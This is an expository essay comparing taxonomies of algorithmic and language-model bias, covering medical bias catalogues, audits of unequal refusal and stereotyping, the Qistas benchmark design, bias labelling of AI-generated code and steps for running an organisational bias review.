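Richardson and Gilbert described the survey by Mehrabi and colleagues as "not organized in any format", while Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski describe it as having three groups. The descriptions probably differ because the survey's list changed.

The September 2019 version names 25 types of bias. It lists 23 by number and puts the other two, presentation bias and ranking bias, under user interaction bias without numbers. The list has no groups, but a figure places the types on the arrows of a loop between data, algorithm and user. Richardson and Gilbert's description therefore fits the list but not the figure.

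The final version also uses the loop to organise the text. It puts seven types under "data to algorithm", five under "algorithm to user" and seven under "user to data". Four subtypes of these bring the total to 23 again, by coincidence. Mehrabi and colleagues removed three of the 25 names and added one, the modifiable areal unit problem, in which trends change with the size of the geographical areas being compared.

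The final version of the survey no longer includes cause-effect bias (mistaking correlation for causation), observer bias (researchers projecting their expectations onto a study) or funding bias (reporting results that please whoever paid for them). All three came from one web page about statistical bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski still cite the survey for funding bias. Anyone who uses "the 23 types" as a checklist should therefore specify the version.

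The final version counts as a taxonomy because it has a stated principle for grouping types of bias, but the groups are less distinct than they look. Mehrabi and colleagues call the definitions "intertwined" and say they placed each type where they thought it had the most effect.

### The longer lists in medicine

Medical researchers began listing biases decades earlier. The clinical epidemiologist Sackett published a draft catalogue of biases that can distort research in *Bias in Analytic Research* (1979). Later accounts differ on its length. Aronson, in *When I use a word... Lists of biases and a catalogue*, counts 56 types. The Catalogue of Bias, an online reference from the Centre for Evidence-Based Medicine, credits Sackett with 35 biases in sampling and measurement, and with 56 that can affect case-control and cohort studies. The 35 are probably among the 56.

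*Bias in case-control studies* (Kopec and Esdaile, 1990) reported that even with more biases named, epidemiologists still used different terms for essentially the same bias. Some textbooks had only three classes, which can cover many of the same biases as dozens of specific names. Selection bias concerns who enters a study, and information bias concerns errors in what researchers record about them. Confounding occurs when a third factor creates a misleading association. For example, coffee drinkers may have more heart disease because more of them smoke.

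The largest figure, 235, comes from *Science mapping analysis characterizes 235 biases in biomedical research* (Chavalarias and Ioannidis, 2010), which used text mining to study 17,265,924 items published between 1958 and 2008 in PubMed, a database of biomedical literature. The figure counts bias terms, so synonyms could be counted separately. Only 40 of the terms appeared in the titles or abstracts of more than 100 articles each. A bias may be more common than its term, because researchers can describe a problem without using its name or mention it only in the body of an article.

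Besides naming a bias, each entry in the Catalogue of Bias gives a definition, background, examples from clinical evidence, the effect on how people should interpret results, steps to prevent the bias, and sources. Such a catalogue also needs updating, and Heneghan (2025), in *Catalogue of Bias*, describes a two-day meeting in December 2025 to do this, 46 years after Sackett's paper.

### Human biases behind the technical ones

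*Rolling in the deep of cognitive and AI biases* (Vakali and Tantalaki, 2024) cites a count of more than 180 cognitive biases, which are systematic errors in human thinking. The NIST guide includes 24 human biases, about 13% of that number. That may be enough for the guide's purpose, since many errors of judgement have little bearing on an AI project.

Vakali and Tantalaki did not add all 180 to the list of AI biases. Instead, they looked for links between seven common AI biases and four heuristics, the mental shortcuts that underlie many cognitive biases:

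- **Representativeness:** people judge something by how well it matches an example or stereotype they already have in mind.
- **Availability:** people give too much weight to whatever comes to mind easily or is close at hand.
- **Anchoring and adjustment:** people start from an initial figure or idea and do not move far enough away from it.
- **Affect:** people decide by how they feel about the options.

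A bank's engineers might train a model on records of mobile app users because those records are easy to get (availability) and because the engineers assume that app users resemble other applicants (representativeness). Both shortcuts lead to representation bias, but knowing which one the engineers took could help the bank avoid repeating the mistake. If they settled for convenient data, the bank could require them to compare several sources. If they misjudged who applies for loans, they would need to hear from branch staff.

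These links are possible explanations drawn from published research and reasoning, not observations of particular teams. The engineers might also have chosen the app records because privacy rules kept them from using anything else. In that case, training them to recognise mental shortcuts would not help.

### A crosswalk for three types

A crosswalk matches the types in one taxonomy to those in another. The table below does this for three names that Suresh and Guttag use.

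| Taxonomy | Representation bias | Measurement bias | Evaluation bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mehrabi and colleagues (final version) | Data to algorithm; separate from sampling bias | Data to algorithm; also called reporting bias | Algorithm to user; the examples are unsuitable benchmarks |
| Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski | Data collection; a synonym for sampling bias | No separate entry; closest are instrument, observer and subject bias | Model selection and training; unsuitable test data or metrics |
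| Richardson and Gilbert | Pre-existing, under data collection; separate from sampling bias | No separate entry; subjective labels come under historical bias | Pre-existing, under data processing; unsuitable metrics |
| Vakali and Tantalaki | Includes sampling bias | Poorly chosen or computed features and labels | Unrepresentative benchmarks or unsuitable metrics |

Depending on the taxonomy, sampling bias can be separate from representation bias, a synonym for it or a subtype of it. If one auditor reports sampling bias and another reports representation bias, they may have found the same fault.

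Measurement bias covers several faults that Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski name separately. Instrument bias occurs when a device distorts the data, as when one skin-imaging device shows structures that another misses. Observer bias occurs when annotators' opinions affect the labels, and subject bias occurs when people give wrong information about themselves. These separate names are useful because each fault has its own remedy: checking the device, relabelling the data or asking the questions differently.

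The taxonomies also disagree about familiar examples. Mehrabi and colleagues follow Suresh and Guttag in treating arrests as a faulty measure of crime, which is measurement bias. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski use the same example for sampling bias, because the data leave out offenders the police did not catch. Both descriptions are accurate, but the first suggests finding a better measure of crime, while the second suggests finding the missing offenders.

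Evaluation bias is the type that taxonomies place least consistently. Richardson and Gilbert put it under pre-existing bias because they use this category for the influence of human preferences, and somebody has to choose the metrics. But a team evaluates a model only after building it, and a manager who knows Friedman and Nissenbaum's original meaning would take "pre-existing" to mean that the problem existed in society before the project began. In a single survey, Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski list evaluation bias under model selection and training in their own taxonomy, but under the interpretation of results when they compare their stages with another review.

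The same name can also refer to different problems. Mehrabi and colleagues use "ranking bias" for people's tendency to click more on the top results of a search. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski cite them for the term but use it for the extra attention that papers in leading journals receive. Similarly, Richardson and Gilbert use "proxy" for an attribute that reveals sensitive information, as a postcode can reveal race, rather than for a stand-in measure, such as arrests used to measure crime.

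Three taxonomies classify Simpson's paradox differently. The paradox occurs when a pattern in combined data disappears or reverses within subgroups. Suppose one university department admits 60% of its applicants and another admits 20%, and each admits women and men at the same rate. If 80 of 100 men apply to the first department and 20 to the second, while 20 of 100 women apply to the first and 80 to the second, the university admits 52% of the men and 28% of the women. Mehrabi and colleagues class the paradox as aggregation bias, Richardson and Gilbert as a technical bias of computer tools, and Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski as an error in data analysis.

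Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski also misapply the name "Simpson's paradox" to the dispute over COMPAS. The newsroom ProPublica found that the tool had given a high-risk rating to 44.9% of Black defendants who did not reoffend, compared with 23.5% of white ones. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, responded that among defendants rated high-risk, 37% of Black defendants and 41% of white ones did not reoffend. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski treat Northpointe's calculation as the correct one, but the two calculations have different denominators, so both can be right. Nothing reverses when the data are split into subgroups, as it would in Simpson's paradox.

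### Agreement on stages, disagreement on names

*Bias by Design?* (2025) compared nine categorisations and reached a similar conclusion about names. Arias-Duart, Cardello and Cortés matched the categories to five stages of an AI project: design, data, modelling, deployment and monitoring. The categorisations broadly agreed on the stages, but their names and level of detail varied. "Demographic bias" in one paper was a subtype of "representation bias" in another, and "institutional bias" combined historical and aggregation bias.

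All nine categorisations covered data, modelling and deployment, but only five had a design stage and only two had a monitoring stage. Without a design stage, a team could easily overlook a badly chosen goal, and without a monitoring stage, a problem that develops after launch. The agreement on deployment is also weaker than it looks, because two of the nine papers used the label "post-processing". In fairness research, that usually means adjusting a trained model's output, whereas deployment includes what people then do with the output.

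Arias-Duart and colleagues looked for bias in a Spanish project on diseases of old age. The project's hearing-loss study used a standard list of occupations that had no entry for homemakers. When researchers added one, it applied to 35% of the women and none of the men. Arias-Duart and colleagues class the omission as labelling bias, a kind of measurement bias. In Richardson and Gilbert's taxonomy, it could be representation bias, which can come from unsuitable attributes, or data processing bias, which can come from how people categorise data. The remedy is the same under any of these names, so the disagreement would matter little to the hospital, though it would matter to an office that counts biases by type across many hospitals.

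### Where researchers have looked

Taxonomies mostly list biases drawn from published papers, so they partly reflect what researchers choose to study. *A Systematic Mapping on Software Fairness* (Nepomuceno and Petrillo, 2025) classified 95 papers by the type of bias they address. Of these, 64 address model bias, 34 data bias and 13 user bias, with some papers in more than one group.

Nepomuceno and Petrillo use the term "user bias" for bias that people introduce while they plan and design software. A loan officer who trusts a score too much would not obviously fit this definition, so the 13 papers on user bias do not show how much research there is on such behaviour. Their count by stage is a better guide. Only seven papers dealt with deployment and nine with maintenance, while 46 dealt with implementation.

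The count of 64 papers on model bias partly reflects where researchers look for bias, which may differ from where it originates. Thirteen of the 95 papers proposed ways to test or verify systems, and Nepomuceno and Petrillo classed 12 of those under model bias. A test of a finished model can reveal unfair output, but the cause may lie in the data, so the count does not show that models are the main source of bias.

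Taxonomies of sources depend on research into causes, which is comparatively scarce. Of the 95 papers, 75 tried to find bias, 56 to reduce it and 21 to explain it. Seven of the 13 papers on user bias tried to explain bias, compared with 14 of the other 82. About half of the 95 papers used the same dataset, on incomes in the US census. Biases that arise only in hospitals or schools are unlikely to show up there.

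The mapping covers software engineering better than it covers research on algorithmic bias as a whole. Nepomuceno and Petrillo searched one database for computer science papers with both "software" and "fairness" in the title, abstract or keywords. They excluded surveys, papers shorter than eight pages and papers not written in English. A sociologist's study of how judges use risk scores would probably not appear in their results.

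### Why the totals cannot be compared

One might try to measure a taxonomy's coverage as a fraction:

coverage = known biases that the taxonomy includes / all known biases

The share of known biases that a taxonomy covers can be measured only if everyone agrees on what counts as a bias and where one type ends and the next begins. Mehrabi and colleagues list representation, sampling, population and self-selection bias separately, but all four fit within Suresh and Guttag's representation bias. Suppose these four and deployment bias were the only known biases. Mehrabi and colleagues' list, which lacks deployment bias, would cover four out of five, or 80%. If the four counted as one type, the same list would cover one out of two, or 50%.

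The published totals differ in both respects:

| Work | Total | What it counts | What qualifies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suresh and Guttag | 7 | Sources of harm in the life cycle | Harm from machine learning |
| Richardson and Gilbert | 14 or 19 | Named types, without or with grouping terms | Biases in the fairness literature |
| Mehrabi and colleagues | 23 | Named types, including four subtypes | Biases that can make machine learning unfair |
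| Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski | Over 40 | Possible sources of error | Systematic error, fair or unfair |
| Sackett | 56 | Named types | Distortions of clinical research |
| Vakali and Tantalaki | Over 180 | Cognitive biases that they cite but do not list | Errors in human thinking |
| Chavalarias and Ioannidis | 235 | Terms in a text search | Names for bias in biomedical research |

Some lists also name biases by the people affected. In the Spanish health project, Arias-Duart and colleagues found sex, gender and age bias, among others, and sorted them under Suresh and Guttag's types. Such a list grows with every characteristic someone examines, even if the cause is the same. If one faulty sample contains too few women, old people and people from rural areas, it could count as three biases or one.

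### Whether the catalogue already exists

Richardson and Gilbert were arguably asking for something that already existed, if practitioners needed only names and definitions. Several classifications had appeared before their review, which discusses some of them, including the list of 23 types, before adding a tree of its own.

Practitioners had also asked for help recognising and responding to biases, but the surveys offer less of this. Mehrabi and colleagues usually give a definition and an example for each type. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski do the same and discuss detection separately, reporting a lack of guidelines and of widely used algorithms for finding bias in data and models. Fahse and colleagues pair biases with methods, but only for eight types. None of these works matches the Catalogue of Bias, where each entry covers examples, consequences and prevention, and the editors keep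 revising the text. The Alan Turing Institute's taxonomy is another candidate. Language models also have biases that most of the older lists hardly mention.

The claim is therefore true of lists of names, but not of a maintained reference work with tests and remedies for each type of bias. Another survey of names would do little to fill that gap, and any new terms it introduced would make the crosswalk longer.

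### Whether a longer list is better

The best argument for a longer list is that a specific entry can prompt a check that a broad one would not. Mikołajczyk-Bareła and Grochowski describe a model that detected breast cancer in mammograms with unexpectedly high accuracy. Some of the images had white pixels near the edge because the X-ray machine's collimator was misaligned. These marks appeared only in images from cancer patients, which came from a wider range of years, and they raised the model's accuracy by about seven percentage points. Radiologists often ignore such marks, and a team that knows only the term "measurement bias" might not look for them, but an entry on how equipment and file handling alter images could lead it to check.

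Longer lists also take more work to use. If a team spends 20 minutes on each entry, seven entries take a little over two hours and 43 take more than 14. Much of the extra time may go on synonyms or on types that do not apply, such as bias against papers that another conference has rejected. A team using the 23 types from Mehrabi and colleagues could still miss deployment bias.

An entry is worth adding to a taxonomy if it prompts someone to check something that the other entries would not. Sometimes a new example under an existing type is enough. The mammogram case could appear under measurement bias, with an instruction to check whether the images of sick and healthy patients came from the same machines and years. A taxonomy of seven types could hold dozens of such examples, and a hospital could pick out the ones about medical images.

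## Classifying bias in language models and other generative systems

A bank that trains its own lending model can inspect the records, labels and training method. It usually can't do this if it buys access to a language model, because developers seldom disclose what they trained the model on. Suppose the bank uses such a model to write to customers, and the letters treat women's businesses as hobbies. The cause could be the model's initial training text, later training meant to make it polite and safe, or the bank's own instructions, which are the only one of the three that the bank can examine.

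Intended use is also less helpful for classifying bias in a general language model, which has no single purpose. In Danks and London's example of a self-driving car, the type of bias depended on where the company meant the car to run. A language model's association of nursing with women may be accurate in an answer about employment statistics but harmful in a job advertisement.

*Rethinking Fairness in LLM-Based Recommender Systems* (Ma, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes the many ways bias can enter a recommender system that uses a language model. Conventional recommendation software learns mainly from what people clicked or bought. With a language model, bias can also come from associations in the training text, the wording of the prompt, the order of the listed candidates, or the method that turns the model's probabilities into words. If the system keeps suggesting famous films, their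 popularity in the click records and their prominence in the training text are both plausible causes, and the two are hard to separate.

### Sorting by what appears in the output

Many researchers therefore sort biases by how they show in a model's output. Four forms come up often:

- **Stereotyping:** the model attributes a trait to people because of the group they belong to.
- **Unequal refusal:** the model declines requests about one group more often than the same requests about another.
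- **Unequal quality:** the model answers every request, but its answers about some groups are shorter, vaguer or less accurate.
- **Framing:** the facts are right, but the choice of words favours one side, as when a model calls an uprising a riot.

Anyone who can send prompts to a model, including a buyer or an outside auditor, can look for these forms of bias. But knowing the form of a bias doesn't show how to fix it. The bank could rewrite its instructions, filter the letters or change supplier, and might have to try all three.

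Lists of output types also differ with their purpose. *LLM BiasScope* (2026), a tool for comparing chatbots, covers generalisations, unfairness and stereotypes because these are directly visible in short replies. It leaves out framing as a category for news articles. To measure political bias, OpenAI made framing central. Four of the five types in its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* are dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, presenting political opinions as the model's own, and covering one side more fully. The fifth, according to The Decoder, is unjustified refusal of political questions.

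### Saying what counts as bias

A visible difference in output is not enough to show harm. *Language (Technology) is Power* (Blodgett, Barocas and colleagues, 2020) reviewed 146 papers on bias in language technology and found that many never explained why the bias they described was harmful. About 16% gave only a vague motivation or none, and 32% had no apparent ethical concern, often focusing on accuracy instead.

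The papers also used the same term for different problems. Some researchers used "racial bias" for a model that placed African American names closer to unpleasant words, and others used it for software that rated tweets in African American English as more offensive. The first problem concerns how a system represents people, while the second affects people who are trying to speak.

Researchers' stated motives often did not match their methods. Thirty papers gave allocative harm, such as losing a job opportunity, as a motive, but only four offered a way to measure or reduce it. Fifty papers gave stereotyping as a motive, and 58 offered a way to measure or reduce it. Some researchers justified measuring stereotypes by saying they could affect CV screening, but did not measure that effect. Blodgett and colleagues asked researchers to state which behaviour is harmful, in what way, to whom and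 why.

*This Prompt is Measuring &lt;MASK&gt;* (Goldfarb-Tarrant, Ungless and colleagues, 2023) classifies tests for bias rather than biases themselves. Its taxonomy separates what a test is meant to measure, including how a good model would behave, from how the test measures it, which covers its prompts, groups and scoring. Of 90 tests, 11% were unclear about which bias they measured and 22% about how a good model should behave.

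One of those tests has a model fill the blank in "People who came from ___ are pirates". Its designers count the model as biased if it gives some countries a higher probability than others, such as Somalia over Austria. But Austria has no coast, so equal probabilities would require the model to ignore geography. Another method, used in 26% of the tests, checks whether text about marginalised groups is more negative in tone. This would miss a model that keeps describing women as caring, because that stereotype is positive in tone.

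Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, divide measurement into four levels. For the bank's letters they might look like this:

1. **Background concept:** stereotyping of women.
2. **Systematised concept:** a letter attributes to a customer a trait commonly ascribed to women, with nothing in her file to support it.
3. **Instrument:** 200 pairs of prompts that differ only in the customer's name, with scoring rules for two readers.
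4. **Measurements:** the readers' scores for each letter.

Wallach and her co-authors observe that machine learning researchers tend to go straight from the background concept to the instrument, skipping the second level between them. Without that level, nobody can tell which of two conflicting instruments is wrong. *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) defines even-handedness as equal depth, engagement and quality of analysis for opposing views. Anthropic used a Claude model to grade replies and checked the results with GPT-5, and the two graders sometimes disagreed. According to the *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair of replies in which one was friendly and neutral but ignored the request. Such pairs don't meet Anthropic's definition, so GPT-5 was wrong to pass them.

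### Why each form needs its own test

A model can avoid biased sentences about a group by refusing to write about it. In *Refusal Is Not Scored*, Kashif, Sadek and colleagues (2026) tested whether common instruments detect such refusals. They gave three small open models prompts about Americans and North Koreans with various mental health conditions, such as whether to rent one of them a room. Only Llama 3.1 (8B) refused. In the first set of prompts, it declined 43 of 60 about North Koreans and 20 of 60 about Americans. In the second, which concerned practical decisions such as housing assistance, it declined 58 about North Koreans and 33 about Americans.

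Some audits discard refusals before scoring, which removes this difference. When the researchers put the refusals back, none of their seven instruments identified the problem. A dictionary of biased terms matched almost nothing in the refusals, so including them made the model look fairer to North Koreans. Another dictionary showed a gap, but only because its software split "can't" in two and "can" was on its list of hurtful words.

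Better dictionaries wouldn't solve this, because each instrument scores one reply at a time, and unequal refusal can only be detected by comparing two sets of replies. Kashif and colleagues recommend reporting refusal rates by group alongside the bias in completed answers. Refusals are also easy to miscount. A search that recognised only straight apostrophes would have missed 20 refusals about North Koreans and reduced the ratio in the second set from 1.76 to 1.15. The size of these gaps may be peculiar to one small model, but any audit that uses such instruments alone would miss unequal refusal.

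A model's measured bias also depends on the task. Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Redirected, Not Removed*, tested seven models for nine kinds of bias across seven tasks. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose which group should get a role or resource, it refused 22.9% of the prompts and chose the stereotypical answer on all the others. When it completed sentences, it refused 1.6% and chose the stereotypical answer on 57% of the others.

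Researchers at the vendor Enkrypt AI conclude that models resist stereotypes in obvious tests but reproduce them in subtle ones. Their own example doesn't fit this conclusion well. Even with refusals counted as unbiased, GPT-5.4-mini gave stereotyped answers to 77% of the decision prompts, the obvious test, and to 56% of the sentences. The example does show that a result from one task is a poor guide to another.

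### Qistas: cutting a taxonomy to what it can test

In *Qistas*, Alseelawi and Aljumaily (2026) designed a test of how language models treat Iraq's regional, religious and political communities. They started from a general taxonomy with 13 domains, 9 forms of bias and 6 stages at which bias can emerge. The taxonomy allows 702 combinations, and they call it "useful as a map and useless as a measurement plan". Their pilot used three domains and five forms, and left out the stages.

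| Form | How they test it | Social and regional | Religious | Historical and political |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetry | Change only the group in a request, then compare the answers | Yes | Yes | Facts only |
| Differential refusal | Make the same legitimate request about two groups | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stereotype reliance | Ask a question that the text does not answer | Yes | No | No |
| Framing | Ask for a description of a documented event, then record loaded terms | Yes | No | Small sample |
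| Register gap | Put the same prompt in standard and Iraqi Arabic | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The paper includes only forms of bias for which a tested measure was available. It leaves sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), biased decisions, selective emphasis and declared ideological leanings for later work. It also excludes ten domains without listing them, so readers can't judge those exclusions.

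The researchers give reasons for marking four combinations "No". Testing for religious stereotypes would require writing down a sectarian stereotype and marking it as the expected error, which would reproduce the harm they wanted to detect. The same objection applies to historical and political stereotypes. A religious framing test needs an event whose facts are undisputed, and the researchers found none that met their rules. A refusal test needs a request that is clearly legitimate whichever group it mentions, but in the political domain the political framing itself varies.

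The stereotype test shows how much a sound measure depends on detail. In one example, a student from Karbala and another from Dhi Qar apply for a scholarship, and one of them misses the deadline. The model has to identify which student was late, and the right answer is that the text doesn't contain enough information to tell. A second version adds a fact that identifies the student, to check that the model can answer when it should.

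An unprejudiced model that never answers that it is uncertain, and instead guesses between the two students, will give the stereotypical answer half the time, not a third, even though there are three possible answers. Alseelawi and Aljumaily therefore count only answers that name a student and compare the stereotypical share with one half. Excluding the other answers makes the test less sensitive. If a model names a student in 30 of 60 questions, the stereotypical share of those 30 answers has to reach about 72% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

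The refusal test has the same weakness. Suppose a model answers one request and refuses its counterpart in 15 of 50 pairs. The test will reliably detect a bias only if about 13 of those 15 refusals affect the same group, so a model that refuses one group twice as often as another could easily pass.

Writing the items was harder than choosing the forms. Alseelawi reviewed 25 groups of draft items against a checklist and found that 24 needed correction. Three prompts revealed what was being tested by asking for qualities such as balance, and five supposed Iraqi Arabic versions were empty placeholders. Aljumaily, who reviewed the same drafts independently, accepted four groups. The two reviewers agreed on 65% of the individual checks. They always agreed on whether parts were missing, but much less often on whether a text sounded natural.

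Qistas has no results for any model yet. Its two authors published their hypotheses in advance, partly because they are on the team building Iraq's first large language model, which might one day be tested with Qistas.

### Labelling rules for AI-generated code

Language models also write software, and a biased program can repeat its bias each time it runs. *A Framework for Identifying, Categorizing, and Explaining Bias in AI-Generated Code* (Basha, Ribeiro and Rodríguez-Pérez, 2026) collects 15 types of bias from earlier research and keeps six that a reader can recognise in a single short piece of Python code. It removes allocation, measurement and optimisation bias and platform lock-in, among others, because recognising them requires knowledge of the wider system.

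Two authors labelled 784 pieces of code and could assign several types to the same piece. They compared their labels with those of language models. The table gives the results for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Precision is the share of Gemini's labels that the two authors had also given, and recall is the share of the authors' labels that Gemini found.

| Type | What the code does | Share of pieces | Precision | Recall |
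|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming or documentation | Links a group to a trait in a name or comment | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Stereotype | Builds a belief about a group into its logic | 56% | 78% | 97% |
| Demographic | Treats people differently by group | 52% | 72% | 96% |
| Representational | Gives a favourable label or opportunity to one group only | 14% | 66% | 79% |
| Threshold | Decides an outcome by a rigid cut-off | 14% | 75% | 98% |
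| Proxy | Uses a neutral variable that stands in for a group | 0.6% | 3% | 20% |

To keep the labels consistent, Basha and colleagues wrote rules about which ones could go together. Threshold bias requires a comparison with a cut-off. Proxy bias applies only if the code doesn't mention a protected attribute, such as gender or age. Representational bias requires a favourable outcome and a protected attribute. So if a program makes every man a team leader, annotators can call the bias demographic but not proxy, because the code mentions gender.

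These rules settle many disputes in advance, but the published labelling template contradicts two of them. It allows the label "proxy bias" for code that names a protected attribute, and "representational bias" for attributes that are not protected. Anyone who reuses the scheme will have to choose whether to follow the rules or the template.

The annotators practised on about 30 pieces of code at a time, discussed their disagreements and refined the guidelines. After five rounds they agreed on about 98% of the annotations. They caution that this figure is not a formal measure of reliability, and it doesn't show how well two newcomers would agree with each other if they had only the written rules.

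The perfect score for naming bias means little because every piece of code had that label, so a program that always applied it would score the same. Only five pieces had proxy bias. Gemini found one of them, and at 3% precision it must have applied the label nearly 40 times. The researchers then used models to label their full set of 7,840 pieces, which produced 358 proxy labels. If those labels were no more precise than Gemini's, only about nine would be correct.

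The results for the other types are more informative, but they probably overstate Gemini's accuracy because the researchers had refined its instructions on 600 of the same 784 pieces. Gemini missed few cases of stereotype, demographic or threshold bias but raised a fair number of false alarms, so it could suit a first screening before a person reviews the code. Proxy bias is harder to detect because the evidence is often outside the program. For example, whether occupation stands in for social class depends on the society in which people use the software.

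### What practitioners need from a test

In *Qistas* and the study of code, researchers decided what to test. For *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025) interviewed 12 people whose job is to evaluate systems built on language models. Garcia-Gathright, a co-author, had also helped write the 2018 article that probably started the call for taxonomies.

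All 12 participants had rejected public tests because they didn't fit the product. One, for example, needed workplace scenarios rather than general conversation. Many rejected tests that did not clearly define what they measured. Another participant examined a dataset for measuring gender bias in hate-speech detection and found that many of its texts merely contained words about gender. Half were uncomfortable using public datasets because a model may have learned the answers during training.

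Participants also wanted results they could act on. One who had obtained a bias score asked, "when will this number become problematic?" Another needed a large benchmark reduced to about 30 cases that should never fail after a change to the system. Several gave low priority to measuring a harm if they couldn't already see how to reduce it.

Harvey and colleagues do not claim that these problems are typical. They sent unsolicited emails to 73 people and got only one interview that way, so they relied on contacts and referrals. People who had struggled with public tests were probably also more willing to talk. Still, the interviews suggest that a longer list of bias types would help these practitioners less than a precise definition, examples from their own product and guidance on reading the score.

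### What a testable taxonomy leaves out

Narrowing a taxonomy to testable types makes it possible to find errors in applying it. The reviewers of *Qistas* could identify faulty items because each form of bias had a definition and a checklist. A broad entry such as "cultural bias" would have given them nothing to check items against. *Qistas* could also work out how large a bias its test would miss, which few users of a general list could do.

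The six types in the code taxonomy leave out biases that are hard to detect in a single program. Allocation bias is missing because a few lines of Python do not show who gets a job or a loan. Blodgett and colleagues identified the same gap in 2020, finding that researchers cited allocative harm far more often than they measured it. The taxonomy also omits provider bias, in which a model favours one company's services. One program that uses Amazon's cloud is not evidence of this bias, though the same choice across thousands of programs might be.

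Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues note that bias tests with a fixed set of possible answers give more consistent results than tests that use free text, but capture a narrower range of behaviour. Most of the tests they studied identify groups by explicit terms or pronouns. Such tests can miss a model's poor treatment of people who write in a dialect, or its failure to mention some groups at all.

Developers may also be less likely to fix a bias that tests leave out. Kumar and colleagues found the strongest stereotyping on subjects with few published benchmarks, such as caste, and suggest that developers correct mainly what benchmarks cover. There are other possible explanations; for example, the caste prompts may make the stereotypical answer easier to guess. But the pattern is consistent with the behavior of the practitioners who put off measuring harms they had no plan to reduce.

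Types of bias that cannot be tested are worth recording, but not worth including in a test plan, where they would produce only unreliable scores. Ma and colleagues left several cells of their taxonomy nearly empty and explain that the gaps reflect what researchers can currently measure, not what matters. *Qistas* goes further by naming what would reopen each closed combination, such as a panel of experts on disputed religious questions. The bank could do the same for its letters. If it cannot check whether women who receive them go on to apply for fewer loans, its report can list that effect as untested and state what data it would need.

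## Running a bias review with a taxonomy

A bias review works through the types in a taxonomy for one system and ends with a decision about each bias that could arise. At the bank, the reviewers might be the engineer who trained the lending model, a compliance officer, a manager who supervises loan officers, and somebody who can speak for applicants. They would take these steps in order:

1. Choose the types of bias that could matter for this system.
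2. Write down how each one could arise here.
3. Link it to a harm and to the people who would suffer it.
4. Rank the results.
5. Give each one an action, an owner and a deadline.
6. Record the reasoning, including the reasons for setting a type aside.
7. Repeat the review after launch.

### Choosing types and asking how each could arise

The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, publishes a detailed workbook for bias reviews. *AI Fairness in Practice* (Leslie, Rincón and colleagues, 2023) gives civil servants background reading and workshop exercises, which the British data protection regulator helped to test. It pairs a bias self-assessment with bias risk management, so that users who find a risk then plan how to handle it. A taxonomy of about 25 pages at the back maps biases to stages of the project life cycle.

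The workbook's life cycle begins with setting the agenda and choosing the problem, before anyone has gathered data. A bank that starts its review at the data might never ask why it wants to predict late payment when it fears losing money. The workbook also covers what happens after launch in more detail. Suresh and Guttag have one type, deployment bias, where Leslie and colleagues separate three ways staff go wrong. Staff may rely on a system so heavily that they miss its errors, follow its output against better evidence, or distrust it and ignore it.

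Few reviews need every entry in a long taxonomy. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026) describes how the auditing firm Eticas sorts AI risks of all kinds, including privacy and security. A comprehensive Eticas audit covers roughly 10 to 30 of the taxonomy's 70 entries. The firm splits an entry if checking it would take two different methods, and merges two entries if auditors would always test them together. The bank could use the same rule to trim any list of biases before starting its review.

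For each type of bias that remains, the reviewers complete the sentence "this could happen here because...". For measurement bias, they might write "We count a borrower as bad after one late payment, and people with irregular wages pay late more often." Somebody can check that against the records, whereas "Measurement bias could affect our model" is too general to check.

Spotify's work on voice search shows how specific a good answer can be. Springer and colleagues describe voice interfaces that transcribe dialect into standard American English, so a user who asks for the track "You Da Baddest" may get a search for "You're the baddest" and not find it. The team can measure this failure because the track has a correct title. Springer and colleagues also explain that mixing lesser-known songs into a list, a   familiar remedy for recommenders that favour popular music, may not work for voice,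 because a voice interface often returns a single result and few users want to hear ten read aloud.

A later study, *Algorithmic Impact Assessments at Scale* (Ashar, Ginena and colleagues, 2024), suggests that the names of bias types do not prompt this kind of thinking by themselves. It analysed 107 assessments by product teams at a large audio-streaming platform, most likely Spotify, since Cramer is a co-author. Academic frameworks and terms often seemed too vague or broad to get the teams to act, even after training. The assessment form used plainer questions, such as where performance might vary, what the realistic worst case was, and whether the training data represented the diversity of the users.

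Some answers described problems that a general list would probably miss. One system compiled an artist's songs automatically, but only for artists with a minimum number of tracks. Other systems gave less relevant recommendations in newer markets, where the company had little data. The form also included a question about where a risk might come from, with training data, the choice of inputs, model development and design choices listed as possible sources. The bank could likewise use plain questions to find problems, and then a taxonomy to trace their sources more precisely.

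If nobody can complete the sentence, the reviewers should record either "does not apply", with a reason, or "cannot tell", with a note of the missing evidence. The bank cannot tell whether its model misjudges the kinds of people it has always refused, and that would not be clear from a blank cell.

### Linking a bias to a harm

Reviewers need to identify how a bias could harm people before they can rank it, since one bias can cause several kinds of harm. Leslie and colleagues suggest asking how a system could lead to each of three wrongs in anti-discrimination law. Harassment is unwanted or abusive behaviour linked to a protected characteristic, such as sex or race. Direct discrimination is treating people in similar positions differently because of such a characteristic, as when a loan officer holds women to a stricter standard. Indirect discrimination occurs when a rule that looks neutral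 puts one group at a disadvantage, as when a job advertisement demands native English speakers. A lending rule that marks down career breaks may also discriminate indirectly against women.

These questions help a team think about legal exposure, but lawyers and engineers may overlook harms that would be obvious to an applicant. In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) developed a way to ask other people about possible harms early enough to affect the design. They tried it on disease diagnosis and hiring.

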